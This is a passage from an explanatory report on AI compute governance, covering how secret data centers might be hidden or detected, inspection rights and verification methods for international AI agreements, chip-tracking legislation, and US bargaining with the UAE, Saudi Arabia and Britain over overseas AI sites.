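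Underground sites come next in their ranking. A government could pass off the digging as mining, and staff could still reach the hardware to repair it. But the site would have to release its heat somewhere, and instruments that detect underground construction could draw attention to the site even if they couldn't identify it as a data center.

Teague and colleagues consider the seabed the hardest of the three. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 75 to 100 sealed capsules of 2 MW each. The sea would hide the heat well, since even a slow current would keep surface warming within natural variation. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the run about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would stop about every half hour.

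A hidden data center that generated its own power would not appear in a utility's records. Gas turbines are easy to count from above, as they were at Colossus, but a small nuclear reactor would be less obvious. Scher and Thiergart point out that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW, and that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

### The traces a hidden site leaves

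Even a well-disguised data center needs advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. They expect sales records to explain much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

Sales records miss illegal transfers, however. US prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China through an intermediary, according to Epoch AI. Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported. China's government could avoid foreign records by getting chips from Huawei, whose output outsiders can only estimate.

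Electricity use is a weaker clue. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) warns that energy monitoring may catch only large violations. Checking utility records requires the utility's cooperation, and a government with something to hide would refuse access. Customs data on cooling and power equipment could help if the country imports that equipment.

Construction is easier to see, especially for unusual projects such as seabed data centers. Only about 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that a seabed site would need. Analysts can track most of those ships. But if a government finished building before an agreement took effect, there would be no construction left to detect.

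Staff may be the hardest trace to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement and puts more weight on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. How well those three methods work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small site needs few workers, but a frontier project also needs researchers. Scher and Thiergart put the number of people able to contribute to frontier AI or chip production at hundreds to thousands, few enough for a rival to notice if many of them disappeared from public view.

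### How large a secret site could be

The published estimates measure different things, and some describe a single site while others count all the chips a secret project might have.

| Source | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 5,000 chips | One of many small sites that a state could probably hide |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents | A deliberately hidden site that nobody could rule out |
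| Teague and colleagues | 100,000 H100-equivalents | A seabed site, possible for a rich state at great cost |
| Koopmanschap and Barten | About a million chips | All chips left untraced, a rough ceiling for any hidden cluster |
| *Additional research for Plan A* | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | A secret project's total computing, before allowing for detection |

In Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China jointly control AI chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's median estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of September's world total of about 32 million H100-equivalents would be about 480,000, a third of what Colossus 2 has.

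A secret project could hardly put a million H100-equivalents in one place, because they would need about 800 MW of IT power, nearly as much as the whole Abilene campus. A hidden site with 100,000 is much more plausible, though Koopmanschap and Barten still think it would be difficult.

There appears to be no public estimate of the largest site that intelligence agencies would miss if they combined all these methods. Koopmanschap and Barten think deliberate concealment has been studied too little, and their 10 MW limit rests on a single test of satellite images. None of these estimates covers how much computing a particular country, such as China, could hide today.

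A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would have only 7% of Colossus 2's capacity, but it could matter more as training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. If that continued and the secret project kept up with the new methods, two years from now 100,000 H100-equivalents could do what takes 900,000 today.

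## Who can inspect a data center

To learn what a data center's chips are computing, an outsider has to enter the building or see the records of the companies that use it. The host government usually decides who may do either. Officials from other countries need its consent, even to check on a company from their own country.

### Access at four sites

| Site | Who can order entry | What US law adds |
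|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | US federal, state and local officials, each for their own purposes | Court orders for Oracle's and OpenAI's records |
| A US military base | Federal officials whom the military admits | The same orders, though few people may see classified records |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Emirati authorities | Conditions on chip exports, and court orders for OpenAI's records |
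| Horinger, Inner Mongolia | Chinese authorities | Nothing, because Huawei owns the site and designed its chips |

In Texas, the US Constitution generally requires a regulator to get the owner's consent or a warrant before entering a private business. A warrant for a routine inspection is fairly easy to get, but each agency can check only what its own law covers. Environmental officials can check whether Abilene's gas turbines comply with their permit, but they have no power to ask how large a model the chips are training. A criminal investigator could seize servers, but would need evidence of a crime, and training a very large model is not a crime. The information is also divided between companies, since Oracle knows which chips it owns there and OpenAI knows what they are used for.

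In 2024 the United States seemed to be moving toward closer checks. An executive order from President Biden required companies to tell the government about large data centers and frontier training runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed adding regular usage reports and eventually inspections, whose findings would have to match the reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

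On a military base, the commander controls who enters, and anyone who sees classified work needs a security clearance. State and local inspectors have much less power there than in Abilene. In October 2025, the US Air Force offered companies land for AI data centers on five of its bases, so some frontier sites could come under these rules.

Emirati authorities can enter Stargate UAE. The United States has some influence because the site needs American chips, and can require audits as a condition of exporting them, but American auditors would need the UAE to let them in. Brookings plans to compare the powers of host governments, from close allies to adversaries, to demand data.

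The United States has no export license for Horinger that it could attach conditions to. China's Data Security Law of 2021 also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Without a treaty, American officials would have to rely on spies and satellites.

### Rules that follow the company

The chip owner is based in the host country at Abilene, Stargate UAE and Horinger, but the chips at Batam in Indonesia belong to Oracle, an American company. The US government can order Oracle to hand over data it controls there, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 covers customer data that American cloud companies store in any country. US officers can't enter the building unless Indonesia agrees.

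Some rules apply to developers regardless of where they train their models. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. The European Commission can demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model, but it has no right to enter a data center in Texas.

Rules that apply to a location cover everyone who computes there, including foreign developers, but a developer can avoid them by moving its computing elsewhere. Rules that apply to a developer cover its work in both Texas and Abu Dhabi, but regulators then depend on the company to tell them about every site it uses. Such rules also miss developers outside the regulator's jurisdiction. For example, European rules would not cover DeepSeek if it sold nothing in Europe.

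Britain's latest proposal is aimed at developers. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 countries will agree on during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
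- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts would be "potentially embedded within the AI labs", according to a transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. An expert inside OpenAI could in principle follow its work at every site. But the plan does not provide for inspecting data centers, and the UAE is not a G20 member. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, will publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

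Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is seeking this agreement before it passes its own AI law. A separate British cybersecurity bill would bring data centers themselves under security rules for essential services and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

Experts who check a developer may test a different model from the one that runs in the data center. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to compare the two. A protected part of the chip computes a short fingerprint of the model's weights and code and signs it with a secret key, and the inspector compares the fingerprints from the test and the data center. In 2024 they expected this to take one to four years to develop, and they doubted that existing chips could resist a determined government.

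### Audits and location checks on exported chips

US export rules apply to chips, but under a 2024 program, a foreign data center could win standing approval to receive advanced chips if it met security standards and accepted on-site reviews by US officials. These reviews don't catch chips that smugglers divert on the way. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

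The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exported AI chips to have some mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them. The options include inspections, statements by the company and signals from the chip itself. The last of these relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200,000 km per second ÷ 2

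If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 3 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km, which fits a data center in Johor. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, and a delay only makes the chip look farther away. However, if someone extracts the chip's secret key, another device in Johor can answer for it. Chips may also need an internet connection to reply, but the safest training sites are isolated from the internet.

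Location checks would not show who is using a chip over the cloud. A Chinese developer could rent chips in Malaysia without the chips ever leaving the building. An amendment that Huizenga (2026), a Republican congressman, drafted in June would have the government look for mechanisms that can detect illegal access as well as illegal diversion. But it starts with an assessment and incentives for industry.

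In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but he had nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

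A House committee passed the bill 42–0 in March, according to American Compass, an advocacy group that supports it. By July, senators planned to add it to the annual defense bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Congress was expected to publish the final text of the defense bill in December.

Even if the act passes, it may not lead to any inspections. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out in the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House committee's text lists "periodic" audits as one option among several. The Commerce Department would choose, and would have a year to impose the requirement. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, because otherwise a company can move the evidence first. That objection is strong for single chips but weaker for Nvidia's new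 racks, which are harder to move because they are heavy and need liquid cooling wherever they go.

### Inspection under a treaty

No international body can inspect a data center today. A treaty could create one, and arms control offers a precedent for inspection. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors monitored the gate of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

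Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would begin by testing models, then check that countries enforced their own rules, and only later try out data center inspections. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Few companies can make such chips, so this would give most countries a strong reason to join. Belfield expects the system might take years or decades to build.

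Scher and Thiergart set two conditions for where data centers should stand if countries want to verify an agreement.

The first is that AI chips should not share a data center with other computing. One reason is that inspectors can compare a site's electricity use with what its declared chips should draw. At full load, the GPUs in one Abilene building should draw about 104.5 MW. Suppose an ordinary cloud business in the same building drew 10 MW, give or take 2 MW. Undeclared GPUs could hide in that variation:

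2 MW ÷ 2,090 watts per GPU ≈ 960 GPUs

The meter is a rough check even without the cloud business, because the declared chips don't always run at full load. A government may also want to shut a site down in an emergency, and cutting the power would stop any unrelated services there.

The second condition is that AI data centers stay off sensitive military sites. A government would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors onto a base where they might learn about its weapons or operations. But bases are attractive places to build because they already have guards and sometimes air defenses. The UAE's idea of putting military data inside mountains would create the same problem if officials put frontier chips there too.

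Scher and Thiergart estimated that each condition would take one to two years to carry out. They also want countries to gather their chips into fewer data centers, so that inspectors have fewer sites to watch. This would give an attacker fewer targets too.

### What an inspector could check

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long various checks would take to design and put into use:

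| Check | What it would show | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips by serial number | Whether the declared chips are there | Under 1 year |
| Monitoring gates and fences | Whether chips enter or leave | Under 2 years |
| Inspectors reading code | What the chips are computing | 1–2 years |
| Limits on network speed | That groups of chips can't train a large model together | 1–2 years |
| Power readings matched to approved work | Whether the work has changed | Under 2 years |
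| Repeating part of a declared training run | Whether the developer's records are true | 1–5 years |
| Tamper-proof processors beside the chips | Many rules, which regulators could update remotely | 2–5 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the estimates, which assume a political effort like the US response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. No government is known to have started such an effort. In 2026 inspectors could therefore begin with counts, cameras, interviews and, if a government allowed it, reading code. Most other methods still need development.

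**Counting** does not require checking every chip. Suppose an operator has secretly moved 1% of a building's 50,000 chips elsewhere. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, then:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Inspectors would then use cameras and gate checks to detect changes between visits. This works for declared chips, but inspectors would need other ways to find undeclared ones. For new chips, they could start at the factories, since fewer than 20 make the most advanced AI chips.

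**Accounting for computing time** is much harder. The idea is to verify enough of a site's declared work that too little time remains for a forbidden training run. Suppose a treaty banned runs above 10^26 operations, a threshold that Belfield describes as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny. Abilene holds about 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. If they ran at 40% of peak speed, a plausible rate for training, then:

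1,019,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 8.1 × 10^20 operations per second

10^26 ÷ (8.1 × 10^20) ≈ 34 hours

That is 0.4% of a year, so inspectors would have to account for the other 99.6% of the site's computing time. If the limit were ten times higher, they would still have to account for 96%.

Records are unlikely to be that exact. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that needs 10^25 operations in theory may use 1.5 × 10^25. An operator could falsely claim to have repeated calculations and use the difference for a secret run. Belfield describes one proposal that doesn't rely on the operator's claims, in which an auditor sends a puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with something undeclared.

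**Limiting the network** avoids the accounting problem, since chips that can't exchange data quickly can't train a large model together, whatever their records show. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of about 128, with fast links inside each group and a link as slow as 1 megabit per second to everything else. Cameras would watch the cables. A token takes less than 20 bits, so this link could still carry at least 50,000 tokens a second, enough for many text conversations. But a gradient for a model with 10 trillion parameters is 160 terabits:

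160 terabits ÷ 1 megabit per second ≈ 5 years

The low-communication methods that volunteers use would not close this gap. If the groups exchanged updates every 500 steps and compressed them 146-fold, as in the Covenant-72B run, each exchange would take almost 13 days for 83 minutes of training. The gap is narrower for smaller models, and one exchange would take about two hours for a model the size of Covenant-72B.

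This method would also slow honest users who work with images and video, which need faster links. Operators would need a fast mode to load new models, and inspectors would have to supervise it. The larger weakness is reinforcement learning, because the attempts it generates are mostly text and would fit through the slow link to a separate site that updates the weights. Scher and Thiergart accept that a shift toward reinforcement learning could make the limits much less effective.

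**Power and speed readings** can sometimes distinguish training from inference without anyone reading code, but a cheating government could disguise the difference. If training used 40% of a chip's capacity and inference 20%, an operator could run training at half speed to make the two look alike. That would double the time or the number of chips needed, which a rich state might accept. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose that inspectors first read the code of a few approved jobs and record how much power each one draws. After that, inspectors would monitor only the power and ask to see code again if the pattern changed.

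### Keeping secrets from inspectors

The main objection to inspection is that it could leak the information it is meant to protect. A foreign inspector who reads a developer's code might learn how to build a better model, and one with access to the weights could steal the model itself. Scher and Thiergart compare the sensitivity of this information, in some futures, to that of the location of nuclear weapons. Companies already guard information that is much less sensitive. During the hearing with Burnham, Byrne said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published about its safety work.

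The simplest way to protect secrets during an inspection is to use checks that reveal little. Pointing a camera at network cables or counting serial numbers doesn't expose code or model weights. Even limited checks carry some risk, because detailed power readings would collect electrical signals that can reveal a chip's secrets. Inspectors would also see the pumps and switchgear up close, which could help a saboteur, though satellites already show the outdoor equipment.

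If inspectors need to read code, governments could limit the information they take home. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors live at the site, with little contact with their own country, until what they have learned is out of date. Because AI is advancing quickly, that might take months or a couple of years. Inspectors could also watch a model answer harmless questions, so they never see the government's own data.

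A more ambitious option is to have computers, rather than people, check a developer's training runs. The developer would keep encrypted records of the runs and send them to a data center that both governments trust. Computers there would repeat parts of each run and report only whether the results matched. Both sides would have to believe that no chip designer, factory or intelligence agency had hidden a way to extract the data, which is hard when American companies design most of the best chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated that such a center would take one to six years to build.

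The two governments could also jointly build an AI system to examine code and report only whether it broke the rules. The system would have to resist attempts to trick it, and neither government could be sure that the other had not tampered with its training. Until one of these methods works, a government that won't let foreigners read its code can offer chip counts, cameras and slower networks. These could show that its declared chips were not training a very large model together, but would show little about what else the chips were doing.

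## Bargaining over sites in partner countries

The UAE controls the land, the power supply and physical access to a data center in Abu Dhabi, so US officials can't inspect it without the UAE's permission. But the US government can stop Nvidia from shipping chips there. In most foreign investments, the host government's bargaining position improves once the investor has spent its money, for reasons the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon explained in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

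### The obsolescing bargain

Before a company builds a mine, it has more bargaining power than the government because it can invest in another country instead. The government attracts it with low taxes and a long concession. Once the company has paid for the shafts and the railway, it can't move them, and the government can demand a larger share of the profits. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms go out of date once the company has invested. Chile, for example, cut taxes on American copper companies in 1955 to encourage investment, and nationalized their mines in 1971.

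The pattern is weaker when the host still needs something from the company. The political scientist Stephen Kobrin found in 1987 that it did not generally hold in manufacturing, and that foreign companies with fast-changing technology could keep their bargaining power. A data center is like a mine in that nobody can move the buildings or the power plant, but like a high-tech factory in that the chips fit on a cargo plane and need replacing every few years.

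### One gigawatt as an example

Suppose an American company builds and owns a site with one gigawatt of IT power in a partner country. Epoch AI estimates that such a site costs $26 billion for servers and network and $12 billion for everything else. Its 2025 estimate was $44 billion in total, with almost the same split. The other figures in this example are assumed. A dedicated gas plant costs another $3 billion, the buildings and the plant last 15 years, the chips and network last five, and everything loses value evenly over its lifetime.

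| Years after opening | Buildings and power (can't move) | Chips and network (can move) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $15 billion | $26 billion |
| 1 | $14 billion | $20.8 billion |
| 3 | $12 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 5 | $10 billion | $0 |

If the host raised its taxes a year after the data center opened, the company would lose $14 billion by leaving, plus the revenue it missed while the chips were in transit. The host could therefore demand billions of dollars before leaving became cheaper than staying. If the host also refused to let the chips leave the country, the company could lose $34.8 billion. Up to this point, the example fits Vernon's bargain.

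But the site soon needs more chips. Over the 15-year life of the buildings, the owner has to buy three sets:

chips and network: 3 × $26 billion = $78 billion

buildings and power: $15 billion

Chips and network equipment make up 84% of the total cost, and the owner has bought only the first set by opening day. A host country that seized the site couldn't refill it with new chips without the US government's permission.

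The site would also fall behind quickly. At Google's Omaha data center, Epoch AI expects the building due in July 2028 to have ten times the computing capacity of the one that opened in April 2024, using the same 79 MW of power. A government that seized the older building and got no new chips could still run many everyday services there, but it could not compete at the frontier.

The five-year lifespan matters a lot to the host's bargaining position. Epoch AI calculates that a typical one-gigawatt site would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing hardware lasted three years and $7 billion if it lasted seven. The longer chips stay useful, the longer a host could do without new ones, and the more its position would resemble that of a country hosting a mine.

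### The US-UAE agreement of May 2025

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 tried to set one worldwide limit on where American companies could build data centers. They would have had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States, and no more than a quarter outside the United States and 18 close allies, a group that did not include the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it took effect, according to *AI Geoeconomics*, a working paper from Rice University's Baker Institute (Collins and Bronk 2025).

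That month President Trump visited Abu Dhabi, where the two governments announced a country-specific deal, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the planned 5-gigawatt campus as the largest of its kind outside the United States. According to a later Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, the UAE would get Nvidia chips and other advanced American technology in return for cutting its AI ties with China and investing in American data centers for Stargate, the venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

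David Sacks, then the administration's AI czar, wrote that the UAE would fund AI infrastructure in the United States "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE", according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). If he meant equal power capacity, the UAE would have to pay for another 5 gigawatts in the United States to match the full campus, at a cost of about $190 billion at Epoch AI's prices. Emirati officials had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and the Emirati fund MGX was an investor in Stargate.

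In Vernon's model, each side bargains with a single aim, which is doubtful here. IEEE ComSoc also reports that the Emiratis had used $2 billion of cryptocurrency from World Liberty Financial, a company tied to Trump, to invest in a crypto business. There is no public proof that this affected the chip decision, but the investment is a reason not to assume that the US government bargained only for the national interest.

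The chips don't arrive all at once. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would use up a whole year's allowance:

253,000 H100-equivalents ÷ 2.53 per Blackwell GPU = 100,000 GPUs

Filling the full gigawatt with the same chips would use five years of the allowance. Newer chips each draw more power, so G42 would need fewer of them. Even so, Epoch AI's forecast that the gigawatt will be running in January 2028 may still depend on Washington approving more chips. The annual limit lets the US government reconsider the deal every year, after the UAE has already put up the buildings.

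Ownership of the site further weakens the UAE's position. G42 is building the campus, and Epoch AI thinks it will also own the chips. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The host's own company is sinking the money while its foreign customer can wait, which reverses the roles of host and foreigner in Vernon's model.

### The unsigned lease

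OpenAI was supposed to be the campus's first tenant and eventually take 20% of its capacity, or 1 gigawatt. In September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease, citing people familiar with the matter (reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). OpenAI did not respond to the Journal but told Reuters the same month that it was making "good progress" on infrastructure in the UAE.

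The war is an obvious reason to hesitate, since Iran has hit Amazon's data centers in the UAE and threatened the Abu Dhabi site. But OpenAI also had less need of Abu Dhabi than it did in 2025. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The lease runs for 20 years, and Nvidia will back the financing of the first 5 gigawatts (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*). OpenAI thus committed to ten times its planned Emirati capacity while leaving the Emirati lease unsigned. Ohio is not a perfect substitute, because it will take years to build and Abu Dhabi's first stage is due this month.

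On November 2 OpenAI did sign four agreements in Abu Dhabi, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the crown prince. They all concern the use of OpenAI's models, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026):

- ADNOC, the state oil company, will use the models across its operations.
- The Abu Dhabi government will turn some of its regulations into a form that AI can check permits against, starting with food imports.
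- Mubadala, a state investment fund, will use AI to analyze investments.
- A G42 subsidiary will help OpenAI sell to government, businesses and schools for five years.

None of them is a lease for the campus, and no signed lease had become public by early December. But the ADNOC and government projects, at least, will run on chips inside the UAE, so OpenAI is already doing some of its computing there without committing to a gigawatt of capacity.

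The UAE still has money to bargain with. Regional funds were reportedly discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, 2026). A large investor could press for a lease, although nothing public links the financing talks to one. The UAE can also look for other tenants, as its leaders were already doing in 2025. Microsoft had committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure in the country by November 2025 (Latitude Media, *Trump called renewables a security threat*, 2026).

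### Saudi Arabia and Britain

Saudi Arabia made its own deals on the same Trump tour, and Britain got a Stargate project in September 2025.

| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 5 GW, of which 1 GW for OpenAI | Over 6 GW by Humain | 8,000 chips for OpenAI, perhaps rising to 31,000 |
| Local builder | G42 | Humain, backed by the state's investment fund | Nscale, a private cloud company |
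| American companies | OpenAI, no lease signed by September | Google, $10 billion partnership; xAI, 500 MW site | OpenAI, agreed to "explore" using the chips |
| Status | First 200 MW due in December 2026 | Under way | Paused in April 2026 |

Like G42, Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, needs American chips and foreign partners, and it is raising money before it knows how many partners will stay. In September it was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors and maintained that its plans were on schedule, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a report in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. Six gigawatts would cost about $228 billion at Epoch AI's prices, so this round would pay for about 1% of it.

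Saudi Arabia has the advantage of more space than the UAE, and its Red Sea coast is more than 1,000 km from Iran. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said the company holds more than 200 plots of land around the country and counts on that spread to limit disruption, according to DIGITIMES. Unlike a half-built campus, an empty plot is cheap to hold until a tenant is found.

OpenAI paused Stargate UK, its project in Britain, before any money had been sunk into it. When Nscale announced the project, the only site it named was Cobalt Park, which has about 35 MW of data center capacity today. After the pause, Computer Weekly found no construction or planning application for more capacity. OpenAI's first 8,000 chips would have needed only about 17 MW if they were Blackwells, less than 2% of its planned share in Abu Dhabi. The Guardian later found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key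 site before the announcement (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

OpenAI said it would go ahead with Stargate UK when conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). British power costs about four times as much as power in Virginia or Texas, and a grid connection takes three to eight years, according to The Next Web (2026). The price alone would not rule Britain out, since quadrupling it from $60 per MWh would raise the yearly cost of the one-gigawatt site in the earlier example by 23%, from $8.2 billion to $10.1 billion. The wait for a grid connection is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI was also cutting back its spending plans before a stock market listing, and the project was easier to drop because nothing had been built.

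OpenAI named regulation as a condition, so it was also bargaining with a government that wants to write an AI law. This is the opening stage of Vernon's bargain, when the company can still go elsewhere and the host has a strong reason to improve its offer. Such a statement would put less pressure on a country where OpenAI already ran a large site.

### The case for building abroad

American developers can raise huge sums at home, but there are limits, and several depend on private investors. Gulf governments can offer both sites and money. If the matching promise holds, each gigawatt built in Abu Dhabi also brings investment toward one in the United States, which makes the deal attractive even to American officials who would prefer all the chips at home. But nobody has published a binding schedule for the matching investment.

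The need for electricity is a weaker reason to build in any one country. Collins and Bronk argue that adding computing capacity abroad can offset slow growth in the US power supply. But the whole 5-gigawatt campus would cover only 5% of the 100 gigawatts that US AI data centers could need by 2030. The power matters more to a single developer that wants 200 megawatts now and would otherwise wait until 2029 for a grid connection.

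Collins and Bronk care most about keeping China out. They think the United States made one of its largest technology policy mistakes in 25 years when it failed to compete with Huawei over 5G phone networks. Huawei has earned more than $300 billion outside China since 2012, and countries that now distrust its equipment face large bills to remove it, nearly $2.5 billion for Germany by one estimate. Collins and Bronk want the United States and its allies to finance data centers and power plants abroad as a package, so that other countries' AI runs on American and allied equipment. They think China can compete best in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

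The comparison with 5G is less persuasive for frontier sites, because Huawei had plenty of phone network equipment to sell but has few AI chips to spare. Its entire 2026 output, about 880,000 H100-equivalents, would fill less than half of Stargate UAE. A Gulf government's threat to switch to Chinese chips would not be believable today, which is another reason the supplier's side has more bargaining power. Collins and Bronk think the American lead could narrow as Chinese factories improve, particularly in chips for inference.

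Chinese developers could also benefit from American chips abroad by renting them remotely. Collins and Bronk call this the key concern in both the Gulf and Southeast Asia. The UAE has promised to cut its AI ties with China, but the United States needs audits or similar checks to know whether it has done so.

The war has made all these benefits harder to obtain. Aalok Mehta of CSIS expects new data centers in the Gulf to be more expensive and slower to build because of hardening, insurance and disrupted supplies, according to The Next Web. Writers on the region are more optimistic. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) argues that the strikes did not end the region's ambitions and that Iran failed to achieve what it wanted. The Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI) also thinks the case for a US-Gulf technology alliance still holds. Continued construction supports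 both views. But Soliman wrote in May, before anyone outside the talks knew that OpenAI still had no lease in September. He thinks Iran wanted to cause hesitation, so the missing lease may weaken his claim that Iran failed.

### How dependent the United States could become

Brookings argues that host governments could gain lasting influence over American decisions if much of the US AI industry came to rely on sites abroad. A host might use that influence in a diplomatic dispute or a crisis, and the United States would struggle to escape it because moving the computing elsewhere would be slow and expensive. Brookings offers Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, as an imperfect comparison. The United States might also feel obliged to defend the countries that held its data centers.

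This seems to contradict the worked example, in which the supplier keeps the stronger bargaining position. The two arguments mostly differ in time scale. A host government can cut off a data center's power in minutes. A three-month cutoff at a one-gigawatt site would cost the companies using it about $3.5 billion in revenue at SynMax's rate, and a developer in the middle of a training run might fall behind its competitors. An American refusal to send new chips would barely affect the host in those three months, but it would hurt after a few years.

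The United States can respond faster by using Emirati investments on its territory and the air defenses it lends as leverage. But using them against a friendly government would be a serious step, and the host would know that. In a crisis, the host could therefore gain the advantage, as in Vernon's bargain, even if the supplier has it over a decade.

How much this matters depends on how much computing is abroad, which for now is little. OpenAI had secured more than 10 gigawatts of American capacity by April and added 10 more in Ohio, so the planned gigawatt in Abu Dhabi would be about 5% of its total. In January 2028 Stargate UAE would hold about 4% of the computing projected for the sites that Epoch AI tracks, and a smaller share of the world's. Losing it would be expensive, but that would not give the UAE a veto over American policy. Brookings is writing about a future in which "significant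 portions" of the industry are abroad, and it wants the United States to decide what to allow before then.

The UAE's bargaining power also depends on what the chips are used for. Much of the computing in OpenAI's November agreements will serve Abu Dhabi's government and its oil company from chips in the UAE. If the UAE shut those chips down, it would mainly be cutting off its own officials. It would have much more influence over a site that was training OpenAI's next model or serving customers in Europe and India, because a shutdown would hurt others, though the UAE's G42 would still lose its rent.

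Chip licenses don't control either of these things well, because they limit how much computing a country gets but not what share of any one company's work ends up there. The rescinded Diffusion Rule would have capped that share directly. It would also have limited what the United States could offer Gulf states, which gave a president who wanted Emirati money for American data centers a reason to drop it.

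## Bargaining over sites inside the United States

In the United States, a developer has to bargain with several governments at once. A county or city decides whether a site can hold a data center, the state sets taxes and the rules for utilities, and the federal government controls federal land and some permits. These governments often want different things. In 2026 the Trump administration promoted giant AI campuses while voters in many towns voted to keep them out.

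### What each level of government controls

| Level | What it controls | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cities and counties | Zoning, building permits, often the water supply | Boise, Idaho, paused new "mega data centers" in November |
| States | Sales tax exemptions, electricity rules, many air and water permits | Texas stopped issuing environmental permits to data centers in September |
| Washington | Federal land, some environmental permits, chip exports, emergency powers | The Energy Department offered two former uranium plants for AI campuses |

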